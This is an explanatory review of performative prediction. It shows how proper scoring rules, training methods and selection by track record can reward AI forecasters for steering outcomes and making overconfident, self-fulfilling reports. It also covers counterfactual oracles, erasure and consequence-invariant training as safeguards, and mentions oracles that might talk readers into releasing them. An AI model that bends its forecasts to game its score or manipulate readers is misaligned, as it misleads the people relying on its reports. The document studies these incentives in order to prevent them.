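The only correct forecast is 80%, with an expected loss of 0.16. But if the adviser announces 0%, the bill's chance falls to 2.4% and the expected loss is 0.024, the lowest possible. The adviser therefore scores best by making the bill almost certain to fail, and its forecast then looks nearly perfect. Oesterheld and colleagues use a function of this kind to prove that, for any strictly proper rule, the gap between the best-scoring report and the only correct one can come arbitrarily close to 100 percentage points as the slope approaches 1.

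The largest possible error under the log score is about 0.22 times the steepest slope, compared with 0.5 times under the Brier loss. In the release example with a baseline of 60% and α = 0.5, the best report under the log score is about 82%, and the true chance is then 71%. With a baseline of 87.5% and α = 0.2, the best report is about 92%, and the true chance is then 88%. The log score still rewards steering, but it never rewards reporting certainty about an event that remains uncertain, because the penalty for being wrong is infinite.

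### Rules that force near-honesty

If the log score does better than the Brier loss, a purpose-built scoring rule might do better still. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for questions with two outcomes, such a rule can make the error as small as desired if its designer knows a limit on the slope of the reaction function.

Any smooth, strictly proper rule for a yes/no question is determined by an increasing function g(p), the slope of the expected score that correct reports earn. Whenever the best report is strictly between 0 and 1, its error is

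p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p)/g′(p).

For the Brier loss, the ratio g(p)/g′(p) is p − ½, which gives the equation above. To keep the error small everywhere, the ratio must be small everywhere. The exponential function g(p) = e^(Kp) achieves this with a large K because its ratio is always 1/K. Setting K to 50 limits the error to one percentage point when the slope is at most 0.5. In the release example with a baseline of 60% and α = 0.5, the adviser then reports 62% and the true chance is 61%.

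This rule is hardly usable, because the penalty for the same small error grows by a factor of e^50 between 0% and 100%. An error near 67% is penalized about 4,000 times as heavily as the same error near 50%. If an error costs a forecaster one cent when the true chance is 25%, it costs about $720 million when the true chance is 75%. Oesterheld and colleagues note that an AI system trained with such a rule might predict much worse in the range where errors carry almost no penalty.

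Changing the formula can't avoid the problem. Keeping g(p)/g′(p) small requires g to grow by at least a fixed percentage over every short interval, and so at least exponentially. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the stakes of any rule with such a guarantee must vary exponentially, even within the range of probabilities from 25% to 75%. For a given strength of influence, the ratio between the highest and lowest stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

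### Three or more outcomes

With three outcomes, such as a committee passing, rejecting or postponing the audit bill, even extremely high stakes can't make the error arbitrarily small. On a yes/no question the adviser can only move its report up or down, but here it can also move sideways, shifting probability between two outcomes while leaving the third nearly unchanged. Some sideways moves lead to reports that would earn the same score if they were correct. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper rule has a stretch of such reports along which a sideways error lowers the score only slightly. They then construct a reaction function in which moving along that stretch makes the true probabilities more favorable to the forecaster's score.

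When influence is weak, the impossibility proof shows only that an error of about 0.013 times the steepest slope is unavoidable, with error measured as a distance between probability distributions. The Brier score guarantees an error of at most 0.82 times the slope. A rule much better than the Brier score might therefore exist, but it could not make the error arbitrarily small.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five outcomes under the Brier score. For each simulation, they drew five random probability distributions, one for each outcome the forecaster could announce as certain. A less certain forecast produced the corresponding mixture of these distributions. They ran 1,000 simulations and stopped 52 that took more than two minutes, leaving 948.

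On average, the best report missed the resulting probabilities by a distance of 0.100 and was 0.152 from the fixed point. These are straight-line distances, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A distance of 0.100 could mean overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by the same amount, and 0.152 could mean about 11 points each way. The errors varied widely, with a quarter below 0.042 and a quarter above 0.138.

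The theoretical limit on the error was far above the typical error in these simulations. At a slope of 0.5, the limit is 0.447, while the line fitted to the results gives 0.086. The error correlated somewhat more strongly with the location of the fixed point (0.41) than with the strength of influence (0.31), and it tended to be larger when the fixed point was far from equal probabilities.

These averages describe random reaction functions, not AI policy. The simulated slopes mostly lay between about 0.3 and 0.8, which represents much stronger influence than a typical forecast about a committee vote has. The simulations show that strong influence produces substantial misreporting even when the reaction function isn't specially constructed, but they don't estimate how much misreporting to expect from today's AI forecasters.

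### Choosing among several correct forecasts

The funding round discussed earlier had three correct forecasts: 10%, 60% and 90%. A correct forecast of p has an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p), so the losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. An adviser that could announce only correct forecasts would avoid 60% and be indifferent between 10% and 90%. If the highest correct forecast were 95% instead of 90%, the adviser would choose 95%, which has an expected loss of 0.0475.

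Under every strictly proper scoring rule, the graph of the expected score for correct reports curves upwards, so a fixed point between two others can't score best of the three. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that the highest-scoring fixed point on a yes/no question is always the one with the lowest or highest probability of Yes. If the rule treats Yes and No symmetrically, as the Brier and log scores do, the highest-scoring fixed point is the one furthest from 50%, because the outcome is most predictable there.

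In practice, the adviser can also give incorrect forecasts. Its best report on the funding round under the Brier loss is 100%, which gives an expected loss of 0.054. The round then has a 94.6% chance of completion, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the lab's technology. Forecasts of 10% and 90% tie, and the adviser favors the lab only because investors react slightly differently at the low and high ends of the range.

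The exponential rule gives correct reports higher scores when they state higher probabilities. On the question "Will the lab complete its round?", it therefore favors a report close to 90%. If the client asks "Will the round fail?" instead, it favors a report close to 90% for failure. The rule nearly eliminates inaccuracy, but the wording of the question can determine whether the lab survives.

### Paying for something other than accuracy

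An earlier paper, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022), proposed not rewarding accuracy at all. It studied two ways a yes/no forecast can influence the outcome. In the "drift" version, the probability moves part of the way towards the forecast, as in the straight-line model with α between 0 and 1. In the "reversion" version, a confident forecast pushes the probability towards 50%, as when voters stay home because their candidate seems certain to win.

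Chan also let the client audit the expert and impose a penalty that grows with the distance between the report and the baseline. In the release example with α = 0.5, an expected penalty equal to the squared distance from the 60% baseline lowers the best report from 100% to 65%. A penalty ten times as large lowers it to 60.5%. But Chan proves that no finite penalty brings the best report all the way to the baseline as long as a strictly proper score is part of the payment. The proof covers both kinds of influence and every baseline except 0%, 50% and 100%.

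Chan proposes paying the expert a fixed amount whatever happens and relying entirely on the audit penalty. Since the expert can't earn more by making the event predictable, its best report is the baseline. Chan acknowledges several weaknesses. It is unclear what an audit penalty would mean for an AI system, and auditors who can measure how far a report is from the baseline must already know a lot about it. A fixed payment also gives the expert little reason to investigate the question.

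Another problem is that Chan treats any departure from the baseline as manipulation. The baseline is also the correct public forecast under drift, but usually not under reversion. If a candidate has a 90% chance of winning before the forecast, announcing 90% lowers the chance to 64.4% in Chan's model. Chan's rule would reward that announcement even though it is wrong by more than 25 points. The rule suits a client who wants to know what would have happened without the forecast, but not one who wants to know what will happen once it is published.

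Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary score, except one that is the same whatever happens, makes correct forecasts optimal in every performative setting. Their proof also covers forecasts that depend on what the reader does, which a later section discusses. They propose instead penalizing the forecaster only for the squared gap, (p − f(p))², and not for the event's own uncertainty. In the release example, the penalty would then be 0.04 for announcing 100% and zero for announcing 60%, so steering would no longer have an advantage.

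The client can't observe f(p) directly, but can estimate the squared gap if the same forecast produces several outcomes under the same conditions. If the event happens in a share r of n cases, the estimate is

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The last term corrects for chance variation in r. For example, if an adviser gives each of ten equivalent bills a 60% chance of passing and eight pass, the estimate is 0.04 − 0.018, or about 0.022. With only two cases, the estimate is still right on average but very noisy.

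The proposal suits forecasts that a company makes thousands of times, such as delivery estimates. It is much less suited to AI policy, because a committee votes only once on a particular bill and different bills attract different reactions. The rule also gives every correct forecast the same expected score. In the funding round, the adviser would have no incentive to announce 90% rather than 10%, but would need some basis other than the score for choosing between them.

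### What the argument assumes about the forecaster

These results describe the report with the best expected score. A forecaster will choose that report only if it knows how people will react, cares about nothing but the score, and accounts for its own influence.

An adviser doesn't need to know the reaction function exactly to choose its best report, because the expected Brier loss for any report depends only on the average probability the adviser expects that report to produce. If it thinks α is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, it should act as if α were 0.2 and report 63.3% in the release example. If it has no idea which way people will react, and thinks α is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5, the average is zero, so it gains nothing by steering and its best report is the honest 60%.

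Overestimating its influence worsens an adviser's expected score. If it believes α is 0.5 when α is really zero, it will announce 100%, the chance will stay at 60%, and its expected loss will be 0.40 instead of 0.24. This gives a forecaster some reason to be cautious, though one that answers thousands of similar questions could learn the typical reaction.

It is doubtful that human experts care only about the score, since they have reputations and often dislike lying. An adviser that repeatedly called upcoming releases certain would also lose clients when a fifth of those releases didn't happen. An AI system might likewise have learned to be honest for reasons unrelated to its forecasting score. Even a slight preference for honesty would outweigh the gain from steering when a forecast has little influence on the outcome, but the preference would have to be much stronger when the influence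 is strong.

### Processes that hold the outcome fixed

Taking one's own influence into account is the most important of the three conditions. A change in the report affects the expected Brier loss in two ways, as its derivative shows:

2(p − f(p)) − f′(p)(2p − 1).

The first term comes from changing the report relative to the current probability, and the second comes from changing the probability itself. A forecaster that ignores the second term, treating the probability as constant while it adjusts its report, stops adjusting only at a fixed point.

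In the release example with α = 0.5, such a forecaster might start at 100%, but repeated updates would bring it down to 60%. A forecaster that maximized its score by taking into account how its forecast affects the outcome would stay at 100%.

Oesterheld and colleagues find the same difference in several learning processes, including the repeated retraining described earlier. Retraining uses each recorded outcome as a 0 or a 1 and doesn't account for how a different forecast would have changed it, so it can settle at a fixed point. Methods that try out different reports and keep those with the best scores can bring steering back. The next section examines which real training methods do this.

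Another process uses *regret* to evaluate a forecaster. Regret is the difference between the forecaster's total score and the score of an ideal forecaster facing the same outcomes. The ideal forecaster knows the probabilities that the actual forecasts produced, but its own reports don't affect the outcomes. Making the event more predictable therefore helps the ideal forecaster at least as much as the actual one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that average regret falls to zero in the long run if and only if average error does. Even then, the forecasts in the funding round example could keep switching between 10% and 90% forever.

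The two kinds of forecaster correspond to two versions of a game. One player chooses the report, and the other tries to choose the probability that the report causes. If they choose at the same time, at least one player could do better by changing their choice unless the report is a fixed point. If the reporter goes first and knows that the other player will respond, the best report is generally not a fixed point.

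Prediction markets can approximate the first version even if every trader cares only about their own score. Suppose 100 traders with equal stakes each submit a probability, the public sees the average, and α is 0.5. Each trader can move the average only slightly, so they gain little by steering the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a bound that puts each trader's best report under the Brier loss within 0.25 percentage points of the true chance. A trader who supplies half of the money has much more influence, and the same bound allows an error of up to 12.5 points.

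## Which ways of training and choosing AI forecasters could produce steering

Whether an AI adviser gives the report with the best expected score depends on how its developer trained it and on who decides to keep using it. An early study, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), distinguishes the existence of an incentive from a system's response to it. An incentive is *present* if some behavior would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* if the system would learn that behavior given enough training and capacity, and *hidden* if it would not. It is *pursued* if the system behaves that way. For an adviser with influence, an incentive to steer is nearly always present, but many training methods keep it hidden.

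### Training on events that are already over

The safest common method is to train on questions whose answers are already on record. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained OpenAI's openly available language model GPT-OSS-120B this way, on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026. A typical question was whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The model received summaries of articles published up to a cutoff date (January 15 for the tariff question), wrote out its reasoning and gave a probability. It did this eight times per question. Reinforcement learning then made the answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely and the others less likely.

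Turtel and colleagues repeated the training with five strictly proper scoring rules and tested each version on 965 other questions. The untrained model had an average Brier loss of 0.186. Training with the Brier loss or the log score lowered it to about 0.165. The least successful rule, which puts most of its weight on errors near 50%, lowered it to 0.173. Calibration differed more between the rules. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 11.0 percentage points before training, 4.3 after training with the log score and 9.5 after training with the rule that focuses on 50%. The version trained with the Brier loss seems to have drawn more information from the news, while forecasts from the log-score version had less random variation.

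The main comparison used only one training run per scoring rule, and repeated runs with the Brier and log scores showed that the small differences in accuracy between them were partly due to chance. Still, rules that in theory reward the same honest report produced different forecasters. A trained model therefore may not give the best reports calculated in the previous section.

None of these versions could have improved its training score by influencing events. The outcomes were settled before the model answered, and the system that determined them had no access to the forecasts. All eight answers to a question were scored against the same outcome. In the notation used earlier, the slope f′(p) was zero for every training question, which removes the term that rewards steering. The news includes other people's forecasts and what happened afterwards, so a model may learn how investors or legislators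 react to forecasts, but training did not reward it for using that knowledge to influence anyone.

### What happens when such a model gets readers

Training on past events can neither reward nor penalize a tendency to steer, as Rubi and Johannes explain in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. A model might learn to report the probability it believes, or to report whatever will earn the best expected score. Under a proper scoring rule, these two policies give identical answers as long as forecasts have no influence, so scores on past events can't show which one the model has learned. The policies diverge only once people start reading the forecasts. It is also unclear whether the model will then forecast the world as it will be after publication or as it would have been without the forecast.

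Rubi and Johannes argue that training should favor honest reporting over maximizing the score because it is the simpler policy. Both require estimating the probabilities, but maximizing the score takes a further calculation that never helps during training. This argument is reasonable for a system trained only to forecast, but weaker for a general-purpose language model, because developers also train such models by reinforcement learning on other tasks, such as writing software, where planning ahead for a high score does help.

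Turtel and colleagues did not test how their models would respond to having an audience. A simple test would describe the audience in the question. For example, the question could state that a bill has a 40% chance of passing if nobody publishes a forecast, but that the model's forecast p will be published, which makes the chance 0.3 + 0.5p. A model that ignores its influence would answer 40%, one that accounts for it honestly would answer 60%, and one that minimizes its expected Brier loss would answer 100%. An answer of 60% would be only partly reassuring, since models aren't given a formula for how real readers respond, and a model might recognize the question as a test.

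### Learning from forecasts that people have read

Many developers will want to keep training an adviser on new outcomes after its release, since the world changes. If people read its forecasts before the questions resolve, the outcomes partly reflect what it told them. The essay *Predictors as Agents* describes a system that receives video from a camera in an AI lab and is trained to predict what the camera will record next. If the researchers consult the system about which research to pursue or whom to hire, its predictions change what the camera later records.

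Even then, whether training produces steering depends on which forecasts it compares. In the earlier example, a model release has a baseline chance of 60% and an influence of α = 0.5. Suppose the adviser generates two candidate answers, 60% and 70%, and the company publishes one of them.

| Published answer | Resulting chance of release | Expected loss of the 60% answer | Expected loss of the 70% answer |
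|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 65% | 0.23 | 0.23 |

If the developer scores both candidates against the same outcome, 60% scores better when the company publishes 60%, and the two tie when it publishes 70%. On average, training therefore moves the adviser towards 60%, the honest answer. But if the company publishes 60% in some cases and 70% in similar ones, and the developer scores each answer only on the cases where people read it, the loss is 0.24 for 60% and 0.23 for 70%, so training moves the adviser towards 70%. In the same way, training favors 80% over 70%, and so on up to 100%.

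Turtel and colleagues' method compares answers to the same question, so it would probably remain fairly safe on live questions. But developers can easily lose that protection by comparing forecasts scored against different outcomes. They do this when they judge each forecast against the adviser's average score on other questions, which is also a common method, or when they try two prompts in different months and keep the one with the better record.

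Training that moves each forecast directly towards the observed outcome, as in the repeated retraining discussed earlier, doesn't reward steering either, but its results can still differ greatly from those of maximizing the score. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast is correct, because any forecast above 70% brings the risk down to 20% and any other leaves it at 90%.

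Training that pulls the forecast towards outcomes never settles in this example. At 69% most patients die, which pushes the forecast up, and at 71% most survive, which pushes it down. If the steps are small, about two in seven patients end up with extra care, and 70% die overall. A system that had found the forecast with the lowest expected Brier loss would always announce exactly 70%. Nobody would get extra care, and 90% would die. (A perfectly informed hospital would give all of them extra care, and 20% would die.)

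A developer can avoid the problem by training only on forecasts that stayed hidden until the questions resolved. The next section examines this method.

### Keeping the adviser with the best record

Even if no training method rewards steering, people can introduce it by choosing among finished advisers. Suppose a company has two versions of its adviser for questions like the one about the release, again with a baseline of 60% and α = 0.5. One version honestly reports 60%. The other is overconfident and reports 100% whenever its estimate is above 50%. On past events, the honest version has an expected loss of 0.24 and the overconfident one 0.40, so the company would choose the honest one. On published forecasts, the honest version's expected loss is still 0.24, but the overconfident one's is only 0.20. After each version has published 100 forecasts on separate questions, the overconfident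 one will have the better record about five times in six.

A company that chose by public record would therefore usually keep the overconfident version. This could happen without anyone intending to influence a release, and without either version having any information about its readers. In this example, the overconfident version does better only if α is above 0.4. If the influence were weaker, a more mildly overconfident version would still have an advantage, but it would be hard to distinguish from luck.

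Selection can also reward an adviser for the size of its audience. Adviser B tosses a coin and announces 90% or 10% for funding rounds that would otherwise have an even chance. A copy of B with enough followers for an α of 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.154, while an identical copy with an α of 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.346. Clients who pick the copy with the better record give it more influence, which improves its record further.

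Tournaments that hide forecasts until questions resolve, as Metaculus's spring contest did, largely avoid the risk of steering. The risk remains when clients compare public track records, or when a lab decides which version of a forecaster to keep based on how its published forecasts turned out.

Experiments by Krueger and colleagues show that selection can produce steering when ordinary training does not. In one test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round. The system can therefore make a later prediction easier by making an average error at least 0.25 larger in the current round.

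Systems trained in the ordinary way almost never made the bad prediction that helped them later. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, without changing how the systems were scored. This method trains many systems in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of systems from the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the systems often made the bad prediction. Larger populations and more frequent replacement both made this more common.

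A second experiment showed that selection isn't always necessary. It used a game in which a selfish move gains half a point now but costs a full point in the next round. The systems were supposed to consider only the current round, so the selfish move was the right one. A simple learner that kept a running average of the points following each move nevertheless cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous move, so most of its cooperative moves followed other cooperative moves, and its average for cooperating included points that the earlier moves had earned. An adviser that keeps average scores for "bold" and "cautious" forecasts could make a similar mistake if its earlier bold forecasts had already changed what readers do.

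Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that recommends articles. Showing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users left if they disliked the recommendations. With population-based training, the system's predictions of what users would click became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only among systems that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that a system has to be fairly good before it can benefit from influence. The researchers built the possibility of influence into the simulation, so the results show that selection can increase it but don't show how common it is on real sites.

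Their proposed remedy was to keep moving each system between copies of the environment, so that any changes it made would benefit another system. This brought the behavior close to normal levels in most versions of the two simple tests but didn't work on the simulated news site. It would also be hard to use for AI policy, because only one committee votes on a given bill. A company could rotate its advisers among clients, but a forecast given to one client may still affect an outcome that matters to all of them.

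### Search inside the model

Hudson lists four ways an AI could come to exploit its influence even if nobody trains it to. Two are selection and the move from past data to live questions. A third is that developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradually adjusting their weights. The fourth is that a model might search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. The model would then steer while working on a question, even if its training had never rewarded steering.

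Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) is an influential treatment of this possibility. Its characters argue about a machine that will answer any question about the future. The worry they discuss can be written as an argument:

1. To predict well, the machine learns how people respond to predictions, including its own.
2. For some questions, several different answers would each come true if people heard them.
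3. The machine chooses among those answers by how accurate each would turn out to be.
4. It will therefore choose answers that make the world more predictable, whether or not people want that outcome.

The first premise is plausible for language models, which learn from many accounts of markets, campaigns and bank runs. The second holds only when influence is very strong, as in the earlier funding round with correct forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%. (The worry doesn't depend entirely on this premise, since steering can also pay when only one forecast is correct.)

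The third premise is the most doubtful. A mathematician in the story objects that ordinary learning doesn't choose among self-fulfilling answers. It adjusts each answer towards what was observed, and may settle on a self-fulfilling one, go in circles or wander indefinitely. The objection holds for training that pulls forecasts towards outcomes, but it applies less to what a trained model does while it reasons. Current AI forecasters write out long arguments before they answer. If the instructions mention both the scoring rule and the investors who will read the forecast, a capable model could work out which answer would score best. Whether it gives that answer depends on what its training has taught it to aim for.

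The economist in Demski's story compares the machine to a prediction market, where a trader can profit by betting on an event that others consider unlikely and then making it happen. If parts of a model compete for influence over its answers as traders compete for money, they might gain by making events harder for the other parts to predict. This is the opposite of the pressure towards predictability, and the story doesn't settle which character is right. The economist's argument is more speculative, because it depends on an analogy between traders and parts of a neural network.

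A system can also produce self-fulfilling forecasts without searching for one that scores well or knowing that it is the forecaster. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* traces this to a belief that some predictor is always right, combined with revising a forecast until it seems plausible. Suppose a model has read that investors follow an adviser whose forecasts come true. When asked about the funding round, the model guesses what the adviser will announce, estimates how investors will respond, and revises its guess to match. It repeats this until it settles on 10% or 90%, depending on its first guess. If the adviser is the model itself, the answer will be correct once published. Publishing it may also determine the lab's future, even though the model never compared the scores of the two answers.

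### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues try to close these routes with a rule that covers the whole training process, including the objective, the updates and the choice among checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training). No part of the process may reward or select a predictor because of what happens, or what anyone expects to happen, when people use its answers. The developer must therefore choose a checkpoint by its performance on a fixed dataset, not by its error on published forecasts. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, as long as training doesn't reward it for those effects.

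Bengio and colleagues also formalize this idea as *consequence-invariance*. If we swap futures that were equally likely beforehand while leaving the past unchanged, a consequence-invariant predictor's answers must swap in the same way. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance that it moves up equals the published forecast, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct. A predictor could steer the number to +10 by announcing 75% whenever it is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. But moving up and moving down are mirror images, so a consequence-invariant predictor that announces 75% at +3 must announce 25% at −3, and it cannot steer the number to +10 from both +3 and −3. It could still steer the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

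They prove that exact Bayesian reasoning from a fixed dataset has this property. Training aims at such reasoning but only approximates it, so they also prove a bound on how likely it is to produce a dangerous predictor along the way. The bound depends on what share of randomly initialized predictors with about the same training loss would be dangerous. If R is the largest such share at any level of loss, and C is the most by which training can multiply it, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. For example, if at most one in a million is dangerous and training can multiply that share by up to 1,000, the probability is at most one in 1,000.

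The result is reassuring only if C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but acknowledge that neither can be calculated directly in practice. They argue that R is small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. For example, a predictor that checks a mental health chatbot's replies for safety might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users to harm them, and random errors would almost never produce that pattern. They argue that C is small because, without any signal about consequences, nothing in the training would favor the dangerous predictors.

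This reasoning applies better to large, sustained deceptions than to single forecasts about AI. In the funding round, announcing 10% instead of 90% just once could ruin the lab, and neither figure would be an error. The bound doesn't help there, so their design leaves such choices to written criteria outside the predictor.

Bengio and colleagues also don't consider predictors that influence one another, people who misuse an honest predictor, or whether the data contain enough information to recognize a hazard, all of which matter for forecasting AI policy. The formal property is hard to check from a predictor's answers, and its exact relationship to the plain rule about training signals remains an open question. They describe requirements for a system they have not built, and their predictor would not start from an existing language model. Nearly all of today's AI forecasters do start from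 one, so the results don't cover them.

The rule also allows outcomes observed after release to enter the dataset for a later training run as ordinary observations. No single run would then reward steering, but later predictors would learn from outcomes that earlier ones had influenced, much as in repeated retraining. The rule binds only developers, so a company could follow it and still lose clients to a rival whose overconfident forecasts had a better public record because they changed what happened.

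## Scoring only the forecasts that nobody acted on

An adviser can benefit from steering only when its score depends on an outcome that its forecast affected. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed to remove that dependence by scoring an oracle, an AI system that does nothing except answer questions, only on answers that nobody has read. They call this design a *counterfactual oracle*, and the random event that hides an answer an *erasure*.

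They wanted a design that would be safe even if an arbitrarily intelligent system could talk its readers into releasing it from confinement, a more extreme danger than a biased forecast. The same design also removes the reward for influencing a committee vote.

### How erasure works

For each question, the procedure has four steps:

1. The system gives its answer, which goes into storage that nobody can read.
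2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer, say with a probability of 5%.
3. If the draw selects erasure, people never see the answer. An automated program waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise, the system gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

Write ε for the probability of erasure, and let the score be the Brier loss with a minus sign, so that higher is better. The expected reward for reporting p is then

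−ε × [(p − f(∅))² + f(∅)(1 − f(∅))] + (1 − ε) × 0.

The loss no longer depends on the reaction to the published forecast, f(p). The report affects the loss only through the squared gap between p and f(∅), the chance of the event if nobody announces a forecast, so the best report is f(∅). This holds for any value of ε above zero and for any reaction by readers. In the earlier example of a model release with a baseline of 60% and an influence of α = 0.5, the best report with erasure is 60%, whereas the ordinary Brier loss rewarded a report of 100%. The funding round with three correct public forecasts also has a single best answer, because only one probability describes what happens when investors hear no forecast.

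*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same argument using a diagram with two copies of the world, one where people read the system's answer and one where nobody does. The reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads the answer. Nothing the readers do can affect the reward, so the system gains nothing by influencing them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecasts, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to zero. If people saw a forecast, the company's profit was 70% of its original figure plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 with no visible forecast therefore made 7.8 if people saw a forecast of 6. A small neural network trained only on cases where the forecast was erased learned to predict those cases almost perfectly. Its published forecasts remained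 too low, because publishing them raised profits by 30%. By the formula, the typical error was about 4.4, compared with an average forecast of 12.5. For the company in the example, a published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct, but the training did not reward the network for finding it.

Armstrong later restated the design without a reward. In this version, the system sees a history of past observations and forecasts and predicts the next observation. Each erasure leaves a marker in the history. The system always gives the forecast that would be best if such a marker came next, so it answers every question as though nobody will read the answer. For a yes/no event, with h for the history and E for erasure, the method requires that

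P(y = 1 | h, E, p) = P(y = 1 | h, E, p′) for all forecasts p and p′.

The condition is that a hidden forecast has no effect on the outcome, whatever the forecast was. An engineer who sees the hidden figure and mentions it to a client breaks this condition. The marker also provides a rough measure of influence. If the system gives a bill a 60% chance with the marker and 75% without it, its implied estimate of publication's effect is about 15 points.

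### Learning from a few hidden forecasts

The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains that erasure is, in machine learning terms, a way of choosing training examples. The developer hides the answers to a random selection of questions and trains the system only on those questions. People may see the questions, but whoever records the outcomes must not see the hidden answers. Because the selection happens after the system answers, and the system can't predict it, the training questions don't differ systematically from those whose answers people rely on.

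Training on past events lacks this last property, since people read the model's forecasts only after training ends. With erasure, the model trains on live questions whose answers people would normally have read. Rubi and Johannes note that the two methods could therefore produce different forecasters.

But erasure produces little data. An adviser that answers 200 questions about AI in a year, with 5% erasure, will have about 10 scored answers, usually between 5 and 15. Ten are enough to catch gross overconfidence. In the previous section's example, an overconfident adviser that reported 100% usually built a better public record than an honest one that reported 60%. If both are scored on the same 10 erased questions instead, the honest one has the better record about five times in six, and most of the remaining cases are ties.

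Subtler faults take far longer to find. If the second adviser reported 70% instead of 100%, it would take about 384 erased questions, or almost 7,700 in all, for the expected gap between the two records to be twice its standard error. A developer would therefore do most of the training on past events and use erased answers to keep the system up to date and to check for steering.

Raising the erasure rate produces more data but withholds more advice. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove that a trade-off of this kind is fundamental. They study how well findings about an app's existing users apply to all its potential users when both groups react to the app's predictions. They show that the more predictions change the world, the less a developer can learn from it. Their results don't concern erasure directly, but erasure involves the same trade-off,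 because hiding a forecast gives up some influence to get a clean observation.

### What the answer means

A counterfactual oracle's answer is the chance of the event if this forecast is never announced. This can differ greatly from the chance after people read it. The table uses reaction functions from earlier sections and assumes that the funding round has an even chance if investors hear nothing.

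| Question | Oracle's answer | Chance once people read that answer | Correct public forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the lab release its model by June 30? | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Will the audit bill pass committee? | 90% | 36% | 56.25% |
| Will the coding agent delete customer data? | 80% | 20% | about 46% |
| Will the lab complete its funding round? | 50% | 47.6% | 10%, 60% or 90% |

The design suits the coding agent example best, because 80% is the risk if the company carries on as planned, which is what the company needs to know. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues more generally that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want its predictions to be self-defeating.

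Scoring only the erased forecasts also ranks the three invented advisers discussed earlier more fairly. C, whose warnings prevented incidents, moves from last place to first, and B, who tossed a coin, drops from first to last.

The 80% figure is the risk when the draw hides the oracle's answer. This is not quite the risk if nobody intervenes, because it allows for the chance that the company might find the fault without being told. More generally, the answer depends on what people do when it is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is hidden, since otherwise there is no result to score.

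This gives the people asking some control over what they learn. In *Contest*, a 2019 competition that offered $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles, Armstrong suggested how a funder could choose among a million AI safety projects. The funder first commits that, if the answer is erased, it will fund two random teams for a year and compare them. It then asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat a random rival. Usually the answer isn't erased, and the funder can read it and fund that team.

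### The reader is never in the unread world

Heitzig objects that such an answer describes a world the reader isn't in. Someone who asks for a forecast "assuming I never learn this answer" already knows that they will learn it.

This is a good objection to using the answer as a prediction. If an insurer prices the coding agent's risk at 80% after the company has read the same warning and cut the risk to 20%, the insurer will charge far too much. The objection is weaker when the answer is used to make a decision. A doctor who tells a patient "without treatment, this would probably kill you" also describes a world that both intend to avoid, and the patient needs the information to avoid it. The statement remains true after the patient accepts treatment. Likewise, "this bill would have had a 90% chance if we had said nothing" remains true after the bill's opponents start lobbying, whereas "this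 bill has a 90% chance" does not. An adviser that publishes such answers should therefore label them clearly as estimates for a world in which nobody read the forecast.

The adviser could add a second figure for what will happen now that people have read the first. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose could supply it, because it treats the published answer as set from outside and can estimate the chance of the event for any possible answer, or for none. But readers would react to the second figure too, so it would have to be a fixed point, and the adviser would again have to choose one if there are several.

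### When other forecasts stay public

Erasing one oracle's answer doesn't hide the answers of others. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. OpenAI's oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer but people do read DeepMind's, and DeepMind's oracle does the reverse. Each therefore forecasts the reaction to the other's answer, and the two forecasts agree only at a fixed point.

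In the funding round example, suppose investors follow one oracle's answer whenever the other's is hidden. If the first oracle publishes 58%, the second learns to answer with the chance of success that a published 58% produces, which is slightly lower. The first then learns from the second in the same way, and both forecasts drift down towards 10%, as the single adviser's did earlier when it kept updating. Neither oracle gains by steering the outcome, since its own hidden answers affect nothing. But their published forecasts can still deter investors from a round that might have succeeded, which erasure was supposed to prevent.

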